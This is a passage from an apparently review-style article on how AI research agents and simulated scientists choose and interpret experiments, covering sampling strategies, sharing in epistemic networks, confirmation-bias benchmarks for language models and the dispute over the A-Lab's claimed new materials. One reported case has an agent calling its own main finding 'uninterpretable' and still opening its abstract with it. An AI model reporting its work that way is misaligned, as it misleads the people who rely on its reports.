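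Each run began with ten evenly spaced experiments and added ten more in each of 50 rounds. The team ran every combination of strategy and model 20 times, 400 runs in all, then measured how well the regression predicted results across the whole design space. The table compares the final error with that of random choice.

| Simulated behaviour | Novelty | Least confident | Model comparison | Falsification |
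|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting objects | no clear difference | no clear difference | 39% higher | 25% higher |
| Choosing gambles | no clear difference | no clear difference | 1% higher | 2% lower |
| Stroop task | no clear difference | 3% higher | 4% higher | 4% higher |
| Switching tasks | no clear difference | no clear difference | 37% higher | 23% higher |

"Least confident" tests where the regression gives a probability closest to 50%, and "model comparison" tests where two versions of the regression disagree most. Falsification is closer to its ordinary meaning here than in the earlier study, because a separate neural network predicts where the regression will fail worst. Falsification beat random choice once, by a small margin, and lost to it three times. In the task-switching world, falsification and model comparison got worse with every round of data.

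Random choice was therefore a good default in these worlds, though not always the best, and novelty did equally well. The logistic regression could reproduce the basic effects of all four models but had a different form from each of them, so this is another case of choosing experiments with a misspecified model.

Musslick and colleagues attribute the failures to narrow sampling, since the guided strategies mostly collected less varied results. Their plots of the chosen experiments support this for falsification and model comparison. Their statistics are less convincing, because the correlation they report between final error and the variance of the results is positive (0.51), so more varied results went with higher error. That correlation may come from pooling the four worlds, because the gambling world had both the highest error and the most varied results. The least-confident strategy also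 had the least varied results in every world, yet it matched random choice in three. It seeks results near 50%, and settings that are far apart can all give such results. Error probably depends on how widely the agent spreads its settings, which the variance of the results measures poorly.

### When guided choice wins

Ma and colleagues compared their eight methods on 400 dynamical systems, which change over time according to equations. Each agent starts with eight experiments from a limited range and can then run up to 32 of its own. The table gives results for six of the methods.

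| Method | Mechanism recovered | Prediction error | Experiments used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread experiments evenly | 47% | 0.094 | 30.9 |
| Test where candidate models disagree | 57.75% | 0.073 | 28.7 |
| Revise the model when it fits badly | 62% | 0.058 | 25.1 |
| Start with a much larger fixed set of models | 77% | 0.030 | 26.8 |
| Test the whole model class, but choose revisions and experiments separately | 79.5% | 0.020 | 21.6 |
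| Choose revisions and experiments together | 89.5% | 0.012 | 18.7 |

Choosing experiments on which the candidate models disagreed beat spreading experiments evenly by about 11 percentage points. Ma and colleagues emphasise that candidates can agree and all be wrong if they all lack the same mechanism, which probably explains some of the remaining failures. The best method avoids this by proposing a change to the model together with an experiment that would show whether the change is needed.

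In one of their examples, the true response levels off at high values, but the agent starts with a straight-line model. The two are almost indistinguishable within the range of the first eight experiments. The agent considers adding a levelling-off term, calculates where that would make the greatest difference, and runs an experiment there, 2.6 times further out than the edge of its data. The straight line fails at that point, and the revised model correctly predicts a new run. Using theory this way takes the agent beyond the conditions it has already tested, the opposite of what happened to the confirming agents.

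The larger fixed set of models recovered fewer mechanisms than the best method, even though it required fitting 422 candidate models per system rather than 46. More experiments helped the two strongest methods but did not close the gap between them. They recovered 56% and 43% of mechanisms with 8 experiments, and 94.5% and 87.5% with 64.

Even without its training on similar systems, the best method recovered 78.8%, far more than spreading experiments evenly did. Ma and colleagues also tried 200 systems where the right change was missing from the method's human-written list, with mechanisms such as sudden switches and responses that depend on the direction of change. In 88% of these, the method correctly reported that its list was insufficient, and in 5.5% it endorsed a wrong model. An agent that spread its experiments evenly recognised the problem in only 42%.

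The method also did well on problems that Ma and colleagues had not generated themselves. On 63 systems from a public collection called ODEBench, it found the right revision in 69.8% of cases, against 57.1% for the next-best method reported. In a set of simulated physics worlds, it succeeded in 42 of 55 trials, against 34 for the comparison method. Neither test included choosing experiments at random or spreading them evenly, so the results support this form of guided choice only over another form of guided choice.

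### Why the two studies disagree

The results conflict most on the strategy of testing where theories disagree. It did worse than random choice in the study by Dubova and colleagues, but better than spreading experiments evenly in the study by Ma and colleagues. Random choice and even spreading are similar enough that this difference needs explaining.

The measure of success explains only part of the difference between the two studies' results. Dubova and colleagues scored predictions across the whole simulated world, while the main result of Ma and colleagues is the share of mechanisms recovered. But guided choice also had the lower prediction error in Ma and colleagues' study, so scoring that study on prediction would not reverse its result.

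The structure of the two worlds probably matters more. In a dynamical system, the same equations produce the behaviour everywhere, so a single experiment in the right place can show which equations are correct. In a world of clusters, an agent has to visit each cluster to learn about it, so any strategy that concentrates on one area leaves the others unexplained, even if there were good reasons to choose that area.

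Agents also differ in how they can change their models in response to unexpected data. An autoencoder of fixed size can only adjust its weights, so when it adapts to new data in one area it may explain another less well. The best method of Ma and colleagues can add a new kind of term to its equations. Their experiments on parts of the method suggest that it matters how carefully the agent does this. When the agent revised its model simply because the fit was poor, it recovered 62% of mechanisms and made unnecessary changes in 6.8% of the cases in which the original model was adequate. The full method made unnecessary changes in 1.9% of those cases.

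Each experiment in the second study was also more informative, producing 64 measurements over time with noise of only 3% of the response. A guided agent is less likely to follow a false lead when a single experiment provides that much information.

These explanations fit the results, but neither study varied the features one at a time. A direct test would put both kinds of agent in both kinds of world. Until then, the safest reading is that guided choice does well when a few laws cover the whole design space and the agent can revise its model, and badly when knowledge is local and the model is fixed. A laboratory agent often cannot know in advance which situation it is in. This is partly why the random check sample is useful, since it may reveal that the agent's theory is wrong, and little is lost if the theory is right.

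### Copying what appears to work

Agents also choose which of one another's ideas to adopt, and this can narrow the search in much the same way as their choice of experiments. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (Louis and Dubova, 2026) extends the earlier model to study this effect. The researchers ran 2,301 simulations, each with 20 to 200 scientists who together made 2,500 observations. Scientists whose theories seemed poor could copy parts of other scientists' networks. The researchers varied how strongly the scientists preferred to copy theories that appeared successful.

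A strong preference raised the quality of the worst quarter of theories (correlation with actual success 0.36) and lowered that of the best quarter (−0.57). It lowered the average only slightly (−0.05), although average *perceived* success rose. Copying removed bad theories, but it also made the predictions of scientists in the same community more alike. Their predictions typically differed by 5.45 with strong copying and 20.74 with weak copying. With less variety, scientists were less likely to find better theories than the ones they had.

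Louis and Dubova then used an optimisation program to tune the community for the highest perceived success. In all six environments they tried, the resulting settings combined strong copying with the largest theories the simulation allowed. Compared with random settings, these communities ranked at the 81st percentile for perceived success but only the 32nd for actual success. The second figure is uncertain, but its whole range, 15 to 43, is below the median.

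Larger theories made the problem worse because they could fit noise in the data. At the largest size, a theory's popularity no longer had any detectable relation to its quality. This is also relevant to the earlier disagreement, because a more flexible model does not in itself give an agent a way to test and revise that model.

The study's central measure compares perceived success, scored by the average size of the errors, with actual success, scored by the average *percentage* error. These are on different scales, so the size of the gap between them means little. The percentile comparison avoids this problem because it ranks each score separately. All the scientists in any one simulation followed the same copying rule, and a community with a mix of rules might do better.

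Research agents that all build on the top entry on a shared leaderboard would be copying apparent success in this sense. If the leaderboard scores results on data the agents chose, the simulation suggests that the group will quickly lose its worst ideas but will also lose its best ones.

### How much scientists should share

Sharing only data can do harm, as copying theories can. Zollman showed this in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). In his example, four medical researchers can use an old treatment with a known success rate or a new one that is in fact better. They give the new treatment a 33%, 49%, 51% and 66% chance of being better, so only the last two try it. By bad luck, both get results that count slightly against it, each 1.5 times as likely if the new treatment is worse than if it is better.

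When all four researchers share these results, their probabilities that the new treatment is better fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. None of them now thinks it is better, so they all use the old treatment, which gives them no evidence about the new one. The group therefore never returns to the better treatment. This happens 16% of the time with these numbers. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her probability would have stayed at about 56%, and she would have tried the new treatment again.

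Zollman simulated larger groups in which researchers share results along the links of a network. In a complete network, each researcher sees everyone's results, while in a cycle each sees only those of two neighbours. Groups in a cycle were more likely to settle on the better treatment but took much longer. With ten researchers and 1,000 trials per round, groups succeeded about 97% of the time in the cycle and 89% in the complete network. Among networks of six researchers, the most reliable were mostly those with just enough links to keep everyone connected, directly or indirectly.

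Limiting how much researchers share their results can help a group, but only on hard problems. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, point out that the original simulations compared a treatment that works 50% of the time with a new one that works 50.1% of the time. With a difference that small, a batch of 1,000 trials makes the new treatment look worse nearly half the time. If the new treatment works 60% of the time, such a batch almost never does. They varied the success rates, batch sizes and group sizes and found that limited sharing helped only when the two rates were close, the batches small and the researchers few, and that otherwise it slowed the group down.

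Research agents that can run large batches of quick experiments have little reason to hide results from one another. But in a laboratory where each experiment takes a day and the differences between options are small, a shared database could lead every agent to abandon a good option after the same few bad results. Copies of one language model may be especially prone to this if they start with nearly the same beliefs, because none of them would still be optimistic enough to try the option again.

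*How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2022) reviews other ways, besides restricting information, to keep a group testing several ideas. In some models, stubborn scientists help the group because they keep testing an option that everyone else has dropped. Mild confirmation bias can help for the same reason, even though it makes each individual less rational. Wu and O'Connor's real-world example is the cause of stomach ulcers. An influential 1954 study convinced researchers that bacteria could not live in the stomach, and the bacterial explanation did not recover until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall's work in the 1980s. A few researchers who had never heard of the study, or refused to believe it, might have found the cause sooner.

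Wu and O'Connor do not recommend making scientists biased or ignorant, because all these mechanisms delay agreement on good theories as well as bad ones, and some are unethical or impractical. They prefer that funding bodies spread work across topics. People running a group of agents could do this directly by assigning some agents to an unpopular hypothesis for a fixed number of experiments, while leaving all the data open to everyone.

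Wu and O'Connor also describe a model by Wu in which a small group, such as an industrial laboratory, reads everyone else's results but keeps its own secret. That group tends to reach the truth more often than the others. Because the others have less evidence, they spend longer testing poor options, and the secretive group learns from their results. This is one reason Wu and O'Connor support requirements to share industrial research. A company whose AI agents read the public literature but publish little would be in the same position as the secretive group.

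Experiments with people partly support these models. In one, teams of six had to build on earlier inventions to reach better ones. Teams in which everyone saw every invention failed to reach the most advanced technologies, while less connected teams were much more likely to succeed. But the evidence is mixed, and reviewers interpret a 2012 experiment by Mason and Watts differently. Zollman cites it as showing that limited information can help, while Wu and O'Connor cite it as finding a general disadvantage for poorly connected groups.

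## Tests of how language models choose and read experiments

The simulated scientists in those studies chose observations by rules that a programmer had written. A language-model agent usually has no such rules and decides what to test next by generating text, so researchers have to give it something to investigate and record what it does. Most use problems whose answers they already know, and some of the best-studied problems come from psychology.

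### Wason's task and an objection to it

In 1960 Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to find it by proposing other triples. After each triple, the experimenter said only whether it fitted. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. People tended to guess a narrower rule, such as even numbers rising by two, and then to try triples like 8, 10, 12. These fitted both the guess and the real rule, so the answer was yes every time and the guess never improved.

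Six people announced the right rule at their first attempt, and 21 found it eventually. Wason counted how many of the triples each person tried contradicted their current guess (incompatible tests) and how many fitted it (compatible tests). According to *Failing to Falsify*, the average ratio of incompatible to compatible tests was 1.79 for the six and 0.24 for people whose first announcement was wrong.

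Psychologists long took this as proof of an irrational habit. In 1987 Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha objected that a test expected to succeed can still refute a hypothesis if the hypothesis is too broad. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) sets out the possible cases. The table gives an example of each main case. The sequence 2, 4, 6 fits every guess and rule in the table.

| The guess is | Guess | Real rule | A test that refutes the guess |
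|---|---|---|---|
| too narrow | even numbers rising by two | any rising numbers | 1, 2, 3 (breaks the guess, but the answer is yes) |
| too broad | any rising numbers | even numbers rising by two | 1, 2, 3 (fits the guess, but the answer is no) |
| partly right | three even numbers | any rising numbers | either kind: 6, 4, 2 or 1, 2, 3 |

The hidden-band example contains the first two cases. The agent that reported "works above 0.62" had too narrow a law, and only a test where it expected failure could have exposed the band. The agent that started at 0.12 had too broad a law, which a single test at 0.4, where it expected success, would have refuted.

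A low ratio of incompatible tests is therefore a fault only when guesses tend to be too narrow. They did in Wason's task, and *Failing to Falsify* kept that condition by using mostly broad rules.

### Language models at the same task

In *Failing to Falsify*, each of 80 games began with a triple of numbers that fitted four rules, including the hidden one. For example, 79, 43, 31 fits "all prime", "at least one prime", "all positive" and "never increasing". On each of up to 45 turns, the model stated its current guess at the rule, proposed a triple and learned whether it fitted the hidden rule.

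The paper reports results for eleven models, counting three sizes of Qwen3 twice each, with and without long written reasoning before each answer. The others were Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, QwQ-32B and a version of Llama trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Without special instructions, success rates ranged from 6% for the smallest Qwen3 to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All eleven proposed more compatible tests than incompatible ones, and those that proposed a higher proportion of incompatible tests tended to succeed more often.

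That correlation suggests that models succeed by trying to prove themselves wrong. The Qwen3 results complicate this explanation, because reasoning raised success while the ratio fell.

| Model | Success without reasoning | Success with reasoning | Ratio without reasoning | Ratio with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 21% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 34% | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 41% | 0.50 | 0.14 |

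One possible explanation is that the ratio compares each test only with the model's stated guess. The triples 8, 10, 12 and −4, −2, 0 both fit "even numbers rising by two", but only the second tests whether the numbers have to be positive. A model comparing several rival rules can learn a lot from tests that count as compatible.

The researchers also tried two prompts that psychologists developed for people. Think-in-Opposites instructs the model to take a property of the last triple and construct a triple with the opposite property. Dual-Goal instructs it to find two rules at once, one for the triples that fit and one for all the rest. A triple that contradicts the model's guess at the first rule then becomes a natural example of the second rule.

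The paper reports that such prompts raised average success from 42% to 56%. Those figures match the six cases with long reasoning, where success rose to 55% with Think-in-Opposites and 57% with Dual-Goal. In the five cases without long reasoning, average success was 19% with neither prompt, 25% with Think-in-Opposites and 13% with Dual-Goal. Dual-Goal may have lowered success there because it requires a model to keep track of two rules when it cannot keep track of one.

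Models can also learn the habit through training. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models on tests produced under the Think-in-Opposites prompt, then removed the prompt. In the best case, a small model trained on a larger model's tests nearly tripled its success rate. Models trained on their own prompted tests also improved on a different puzzle, in which an agent must work out which objects switch on a machine. They improved less than models given a prompt written for that puzzle. The smaller of the two trained models also became better at correcting its own wrong answers to competition mathematics problems, solving 60% after five retries instead of 33%. The larger model's gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

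### Stronger models test differently

Bertolazzi and colleagues expected the 2-4-6 puzzle to be in language models' training data, so they replaced the numbers with words. A model might receive "pocketed bat, skimmer, tarsius glis" and have to discover that the rule is "animals". Because all three are vertebrates, its first guess is usually too narrow. It has 20 turns to test other triples and announce the rule.

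Each of 12 models played 100 such games. GPT-5.2-Chat did best, succeeding in 75% of games, and only 27% of its tests were ones it expected to fit its guess. Among the models without extended reasoning, the best success rate was 41%, and between 66% and 82% of tests were ones the model expected to fit its guess. Extended reasoning was not enough on its own, since GPT-5-Nano used it and succeeded in only 12% of games.

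Confirming tests were strongly linked to failure (correlation −0.78), but this is partly due to the game's design. When a guess is too narrow, a confirming test can't refute it. The same models might have ranked differently in games where first guesses were usually too broad.

Models also failed because of the hypotheses they considered, since clever testing doesn't help an agent that never thinks of the right category. Some began to guess that all the words started with the same letter or had three vowels. GPT-5.2-Chat made at least one such guess in 92% of the games it lost, significantly more often than in the games it won. These guesses might be a result of losing as much as a cause, because a losing game lasts the full 20 turns and leaves more time for odd ideas.

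### Finding hidden laws

NewtonBench is closer to research. An agent investigates a physical law that the designers have altered so that the agent cannot simply recall it. For example, the agent might set the masses of two bodies and the distance between them, read the force, and try to work out the formula.

Kabra and colleagues used this benchmark and built two of their own. In one, an agent tries to find the rate law of an enzyme reaction by varying seven conditions, such as concentrations, temperature and acidity, without knowing which of them matter. In the other, an agent disturbs the activity of genes to find out which ones switch others on or off.

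The agent LLM-AutoSciLab uses a small language model to sample many candidate explanations. A larger model, GPT-4o-mini, condenses them into a main hypothesis, some rivals and a region worth testing. The agent runs experiments where these candidates disagree until one stays stable when refitted, then switches to experiments that improve the fit.

| Task | LLM-AutoSciLab | Best other method | Language model alone |
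|---|---|---|---|
| Altered physical laws: correct formula | 67.6% | 24.5% | 6.5% |
| Enzyme reactions: correct formula | 35.1% | 31.6% | 0% |
| Gene networks: whole network correct | 31.1% | 6.7% | 0% |

A good fit was a poor guide to whether a method had found the right law. On NewtonBench, a standard equation-fitting program given a fixed dataset fit the data in 74.5% of cases but found the correct formula in only 24.1%. An agent that judged its formulas by their fit would have accepted many wrong ones.

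The enzyme results also bear on misspecification, where the candidate laws leave out the true one. The closest competitor to LLM-AutoSciLab was Bayesian experimental design, which chooses informative tests within a fixed set of candidate laws. On the easy reactions, which follow standard textbook laws, it beat LLM-AutoSciLab by 78% to 56%. On the hard reactions, whose mechanisms go beyond the textbook list, it found none of the laws, while LLM-AutoSciLab found 43%. This matches what theory predicts under misspecification. However, the overall percentages imply that Bayesian experimental design attempted only about three hard reactions and LLM-AutoSciLab attempted 21, so the evidence on hard reactions is limited.

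### Why agents miss the law

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, looked at why agents fail on such problems. They studied failed runs by a simple agent, based on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, that alternates between reasoning and acting. They sorted the failures into four kinds:

- claims that the agent's own data did not support
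- exploration of too narrow a range of hypotheses
- failure to revise a belief after recognising evidence against it
- faulty implementation of a sound idea

Unsupported claims were the most common failure on NewtonBench, and narrow exploration was the most common on the enzyme problems. Failure to revise made up about a quarter of the failures on each. In those cases the agent chose and ran an experiment that could expose its error and noticed that the result conflicted with its hypothesis, but kept the hypothesis.

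Yu and colleagues then built EpiCompass, a scaffold (a program built around a language model to organise its work). It keeps a record of every hypothesis, checks each one against all past experiments and labels each result as supporting the hypothesis, conflicting with it or neutral. The model assigns a degree of belief to each hypothesis, compares four candidates whenever it proposes a new one, and must review the whole record before giving a final answer. The table compares EpiCompass with the simple agent and with Popper, an earlier system that runs extra experiments designed to falsify the current hypothesis.

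| Problems | Model | Simple agent | With Popper | With EpiCompass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical laws | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 46.6% | 53.7% | 60.9% |
| Physical laws | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 37.7% | 44.2% | 53.0% |
| Physical laws | Muse-Glimmer-30B | 66.5% | 66.5% | 72.1% |
| Enzyme reactions | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 64.2% | 75.3% | 79.0% |
| Enzyme reactions | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 87.7% | 70.4% | 90.1% |
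| Enzyme reactions | Muse-Glimmer-30B | 69.1% | 67.9% | 85.2% |

EpiCompass helped every model on both sets of problems. Popper often helped, but it lowered Gemini 3.7 Flash's accuracy on enzyme reactions by 17 points. An agent that tries to refute a correct hypothesis may wrongly reject it, or use experiments that it needed elsewhere.

On NewtonBench, EpiCompass reduced failures to revise from 15.7% to 9.5% of all Flash-Lite runs. Narrow exploration fell much less, from 16.9% to 14.8%. An agent can see from a record that its hypotheses conflict with its results, but it still has to think of better ones. On a third benchmark, in which the agent works out the laws of motion of an invented world, EpiCompass greatly reduced prediction errors, but no model passed more than 15.2% of the tests on its first attempt.

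These figures go out of date quickly. In the study by Kabra and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini on its own matched the numbers in none of the enzyme problems, while the simple agents in the later study scored 64% to 88%. The set-ups differ, but differences between the models probably explain most of a gap that large.

### Evidence that agents collect and ignore

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, studied the same problem across a wider range of work. They ran agents based on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B more than 25,000 times in eight areas, including molecular simulation, identifying unknown ions in a solution and working out the layout of a hidden electrical circuit. For a sample of runs, a language model labelled each step as a hypothesis, test, evidence or change of belief, and linked the steps that depended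 on one another.

In 68% of these runs, the agent ignored at least one result it had obtained. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis that it never tested. It never updated a belief in 71% of runs, and revised one in response to refuting evidence in only 26%. Agents rarely ran several independent tests of the same hypothesis (7%).

Some of these figures are less worrying than they seem, because an agent whose first hypothesis is right has no reason to revise it, and a routine simulation may offer little to revise. Agents ignored evidence most often in routine work (82%), where it may do the least harm, but they still did so in 60% of runs on problems that required forming and testing hypotheses. The labels seem reasonably reliable, since they agreed with human experts' labels about 96% of the time on 25 runs, though they cover only the reasoning that an agent wrote down.

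Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better scaffolds cannot repair these habits and that the underlying models have to change. Their comparison supports a narrower claim, because they tested only two standard scaffolds, which differ mainly in how a model formats its tool requests. Unlike EpiCompass, neither scaffold kept track of hypotheses. The choice between the two accounted for 1.5% of the explained variation in success, compared with 41.4% for the model's reasoning ability.

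The researchers also gave agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run. On routine tasks, one or two steps were enough to improve results. On harder problems, agents improved only when given nearly the whole solution. This is stronger evidence that the weakness lies in the model, though showing an agent good first steps is a different kind of help from making it confront every conflict in its own data.

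Language models can misjudge evidence even when there is no experiment to run. *DERELAB* (2026) tested whether models give up a conclusion when new information counts against it, and found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning task. Several models correctly labelled the new information as weakening the conclusion but said in the same answer that the conclusion still followed. Extended reasoning reduced the bias in Qwen3-32B.

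### Confirmation bias in 100 research tasks

Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, used published science instead of puzzles. They turned papers from seven fields into 100 tasks. For each task, they told the agent what scientists had known and what remained unexplained, but withheld the paper's findings. The agent then planned a study, searched the literature, ran computations and wrote a report. Eight models each attempted every task once, for a total of 800 runs.

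A second AI agent read the code, logs and reports and looked for 45 kinds of failure. It found clear confirmation bias, defined as attending only to favourable data and ignoring failed checks and contrary evidence, in 258 runs (32%), and partial signs in 162 more. The rate of clear cases ranged from 24% for GPT-5-mini to 42% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Claude Opus 4.8 had the fewest failures overall but showed confirmation bias in 37% of its runs, so general ability did not clearly protect against it. Each model had only 100 runs, so some of the differences between models are due to chance.

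Other failures came earlier, when the agent chose what to test. In 45% of runs, it set up a hypothesis that its study could not refute. One agent hypothesized that three technologies had not yet merged into a single established research field, and said it would reject this hypothesis only if more than half of the papers it collected combined all three. About 0.7% did, and the way the agent had defined the collection made it impossible for the share to reach half.

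The most common failure, in 82.5% of runs, was that the agent identified a serious flaw and left it in place. For instance, one agent compared a simple forecasting model with a neural network that had barely learned anything. It called the main finding "uninterpretable" in its own review, then opened its abstract with that finding. Retraining the network would have taken a one-line change. The example shows that an agent can recognise which experiment it needs and still not run it.

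The judging agent may have inflated these rates, because it was instructed to find 25 to 40 separate issues in a typical run, and a program sent back reviews that listed too few. However, human experts also labelled 50 of the runs, and about 85% of the failures the agent reported in those runs matched theirs. Fei and colleagues do not report agreement for confirmation bias specifically, so the 32% is best read as a rough estimate.

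### Newer models and planted hypotheses

*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) tested the strongest models in any of these studies, though companies have since released stronger ones. Ten models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, searched small collections of invented documents to answer factual questions. The agents chose documents instead of experiments, but the decision is similar because each could search and read only a limited number of times and had to decide where to look.

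In one test, the user suggested a wrong answer at the start. This lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by 42 percentage points, while Xiao and Yu detected no loss for Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Sol's searches turned up evidence against the suggestion 41 points less often, so the suggestion had changed what Sol looked for. A better search would have helped Sol, but not the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, which lost 15 points even though it found such evidence as often as it did without the suggestion.

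Opus 5 had a different weakness. It read the evidence well but stopped looking too soon. When the first page of results listed a document supporting the wrong answer above one supporting the right answer, Opus 5 gave the wrong answer 26 percentage points more often than when the order was reversed. With the misleading document first, it never gave the wrong answer in the 58 cases where it opened the correct document, but it was wrong in 43% of the 142 cases where it left that document unopened. When Xiao and Yu gave it all the evidence in full, the order made no difference.

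Agents were also less likely to switch to a productive strategy after a history of failed work. After ten steps along a dead end, Opus 5 switched 15 percentage points less often than after an equally long but neutral history, and Qwen3-Next switched 63.5 points less often. It made no detectable difference whether the transcript described the failed work as the agent's own or as someone else's. The cause seems to be a tendency to continue whatever the transcript already contains, more than pride in past effort. If so, handing a stalled project to a new copy of the agent with the same transcript would not help.

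Xiao and Yu also told agents to seek out contrary evidence or to read both sides. In some cases agents opened more contrary evidence but became less accurate, while in others accuracy improved with little change in what they opened. Counting disconfirming tests or documents can therefore be a misleading way to judge whether a remedy works.

### What puzzles with known answers leave out

In most of these tests, other than the 100 research tasks, the researchers know the answer, so they can identify errors with certainty. The answer is also one that somebody could write down, usually as a short rule or formula, and that the available experiments were enough to find. An agent in a laboratory may face a question whose answer nobody has thought of, or one that its instruments cannot settle.

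In the simulations that Kabra and colleagues used, feedback was also cleaner than in a laboratory, because results contained no noise and experiments never failed. An agent there should drop a hypothesis as soon as one result contradicts it. With real equipment, a surprising result sometimes comes from a blocked tube or a mislabelled sample, so an agent trained to trust every result could become too quick to abandon a true hypothesis. Researchers cannot use these puzzles to determine how readily an agent should drop a hypothesis when results may be wrong.

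*Failing to Falsify* counts a game as a success if any of the model's guesses was right, even one the model later abandoned. This scoring can hide another difficulty, because a research agent also has to know which of its guesses to report.

The failure rates also depend on how the researchers chose the problems. Wason's task and its successors are designed to lead people and models towards guesses that are too narrow. They show that an agent can get stuck in this way, but not how often real research poses such problems. The 100 tasks used by Fei and colleagues are more realistic, but for the 70 that were open-ended, the judge could assess only how sound the work was, not whether the agent's conclusions were true.

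Most of these studies measure how well an agent does when it chooses its own tests, but don't compare this with how the same agent does when its tests are chosen at random. They can therefore show that a model chooses badly, but not that it would have learned more from data it had not chosen. Kabra and colleagues came closest to making this comparison. When they removed the step that uses competing hypotheses to pick experiments, their agent recovered substantially fewer laws and networks on all three benchmarks.

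## What has been observed in autonomous laboratories

In a real laboratory nobody knows the answer in advance, so someone has to re-examine an agent's work to find its mistakes. Outside chemists did so for the A-Lab, a robotic materials laboratory in Berkeley, and the dispute that followed shows in unusual detail how such a system can go wrong.

### The A-Lab's 41 compounds

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, reported that in 17 days the A-Lab made 41 new compounds out of 58 it attempted. The team chose compounds that were predicted to be stable or nearly stable in the Materials Project, a public database of calculated crystal structures, and checked them against a similar database from Google DeepMind.

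The A-Lab decided how to make each target, starting with recipes that imitated published ones. For MgNi(PO₃)₄, one program proposed the ingredients that chemists most often use for magnesium, nickel and phosphorus. Another searched 33,343 published procedures for similar materials and swapped in the missing elements. This produced five recipes, all with a heating temperature of 900 °C, the rounded average of the temperatures a third program had predicted for them.

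When the first recipes failed, an active learning program chose what to try next. Mixtures like these usually react in stages, forming intermediate compounds before the final product. If two mixtures formed the same intermediates at a low temperature, the program assumed that they would give the same result at higher temperatures and tested only one of them further. In the notes published with their paper, Szymanski and colleagues describe how this reduced the number of experiments on one target, CaTiNiP₂O₉. There were 72 possible experiments, from 18 sets of ingredients at four temperatures. Earlier work had shown that one ingredient, calcium hydroxide, turns into another, calcium oxide, when heated, which removed 24 experiments. The remaining sets all led to one of two groups of intermediates. Neither group reacted further in the time allowed, so the program stopped trying to make the target.

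The shortcut works only if the A-Lab identifies the intermediates correctly. If it mistook one intermediate for another, it could skip the mixture that would have worked, and so never collect the data that could expose the mistake. There is no published example of this happening at the A-Lab.

In another campaign, the A-Lab handled a surprise well. Its first four recipes for CaFe₂P₂O₉ gave glassy samples at 1,100 °C. At 800 °C they all gave the same two intermediates, which had little tendency to combine into the target. The A-Lab then tried two new sets of ingredients, and one of them gave a signal that matched no known compound. It treated this as a sign of a different reaction route rather than a failed experiment, followed the route to higher temperatures, and at 1,000 °C obtained a sample that it judged to be 75% target.

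The laboratory's rule was to stop testing recipes for a target once the target made up more than half of a sample. Under this rule, only apparent failures lead to more experiments. Suppose the identification software wrongly reports success for 5% of failed samples, independently each time. A target that cannot form would then have a 23% chance of being counted as made within five recipes.

Some failures came from the robots' limitations. People took over 11 targets whose reactions seemed too slow. They heated six to higher temperatures and reground the other five by hand before heating them again. Each method produced one more compound, which probably explains why the abstract of the best-known critique refers to 43 materials instead of 41.

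### The critique and the correction

The A-Lab identified its products by X-ray diffraction. A powdered crystal scatters X-rays in a pattern of peaks whose positions depend on how its atoms repeat. Compounds that nobody had made had no measured patterns to compare with, so the team trained its identification software partly on calculated structures. The calculations overestimated the volume of a crystal's repeating unit by about 4%, enough to shift the peaks. Another program reduced this error to 1.8%.

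Another program estimated how much of each compound a sample contained. It used Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a calculated pattern until it matches the measured one. The team had trained this program on eight samples of a single compound and tested it on three mixtures of two other compounds.

Within four months, a group from Princeton and University College London had re-examined the diffraction data. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) argued that automated Rietveld refinement was not yet reliable and concluded that the A-Lab had made no new materials. They judged that about two-thirds of its claimed compounds were probably disordered versions of the targets, and that these versions were already known. Most of the other compounds had already been reported.

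Disorder here means that two elements share the same positions in a crystal at random. In the calculated structure of MgNi(PO₃)₄, magnesium and nickel occupy separate positions, but the two ions are almost the same size and can swap places. A disordered crystal can give nearly the same strong peaks as an ordered one and lack only some weak ones. To tell them apart, someone has to fit both structures to the data and compare the results.

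Szymanski and colleagues replied formally in 2026 with an *Author Correction* in *Nature*, more than two years after the original paper. They had reanalysed the diffraction patterns by hand, and reviewers had checked the new analysis. They removed one compound that the training data had included by mistake. Of the 40 remaining successes, they confirmed 36 and found that diffraction alone could not settle the other four. The total therefore fell from 41 out of 58 to 36 out of 57.

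The team conceded much more about novelty in the correction. They explained that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science, and the paper's title now says "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

The correction's 36 and the critics' zero conflict less than they seem to. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that the A-Lab team counted partly disordered versions of a target as successes. The critics asked whether each product was a new material, and by that standard a known disordered compound is a failure. A review, *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), accepts that the A-Lab ran its syntheses automatically but treats the identity of the products as a separate matter. On this evidence, the A-Lab was better at synthesizing materials than at identifying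 them.

### One assumption used twice

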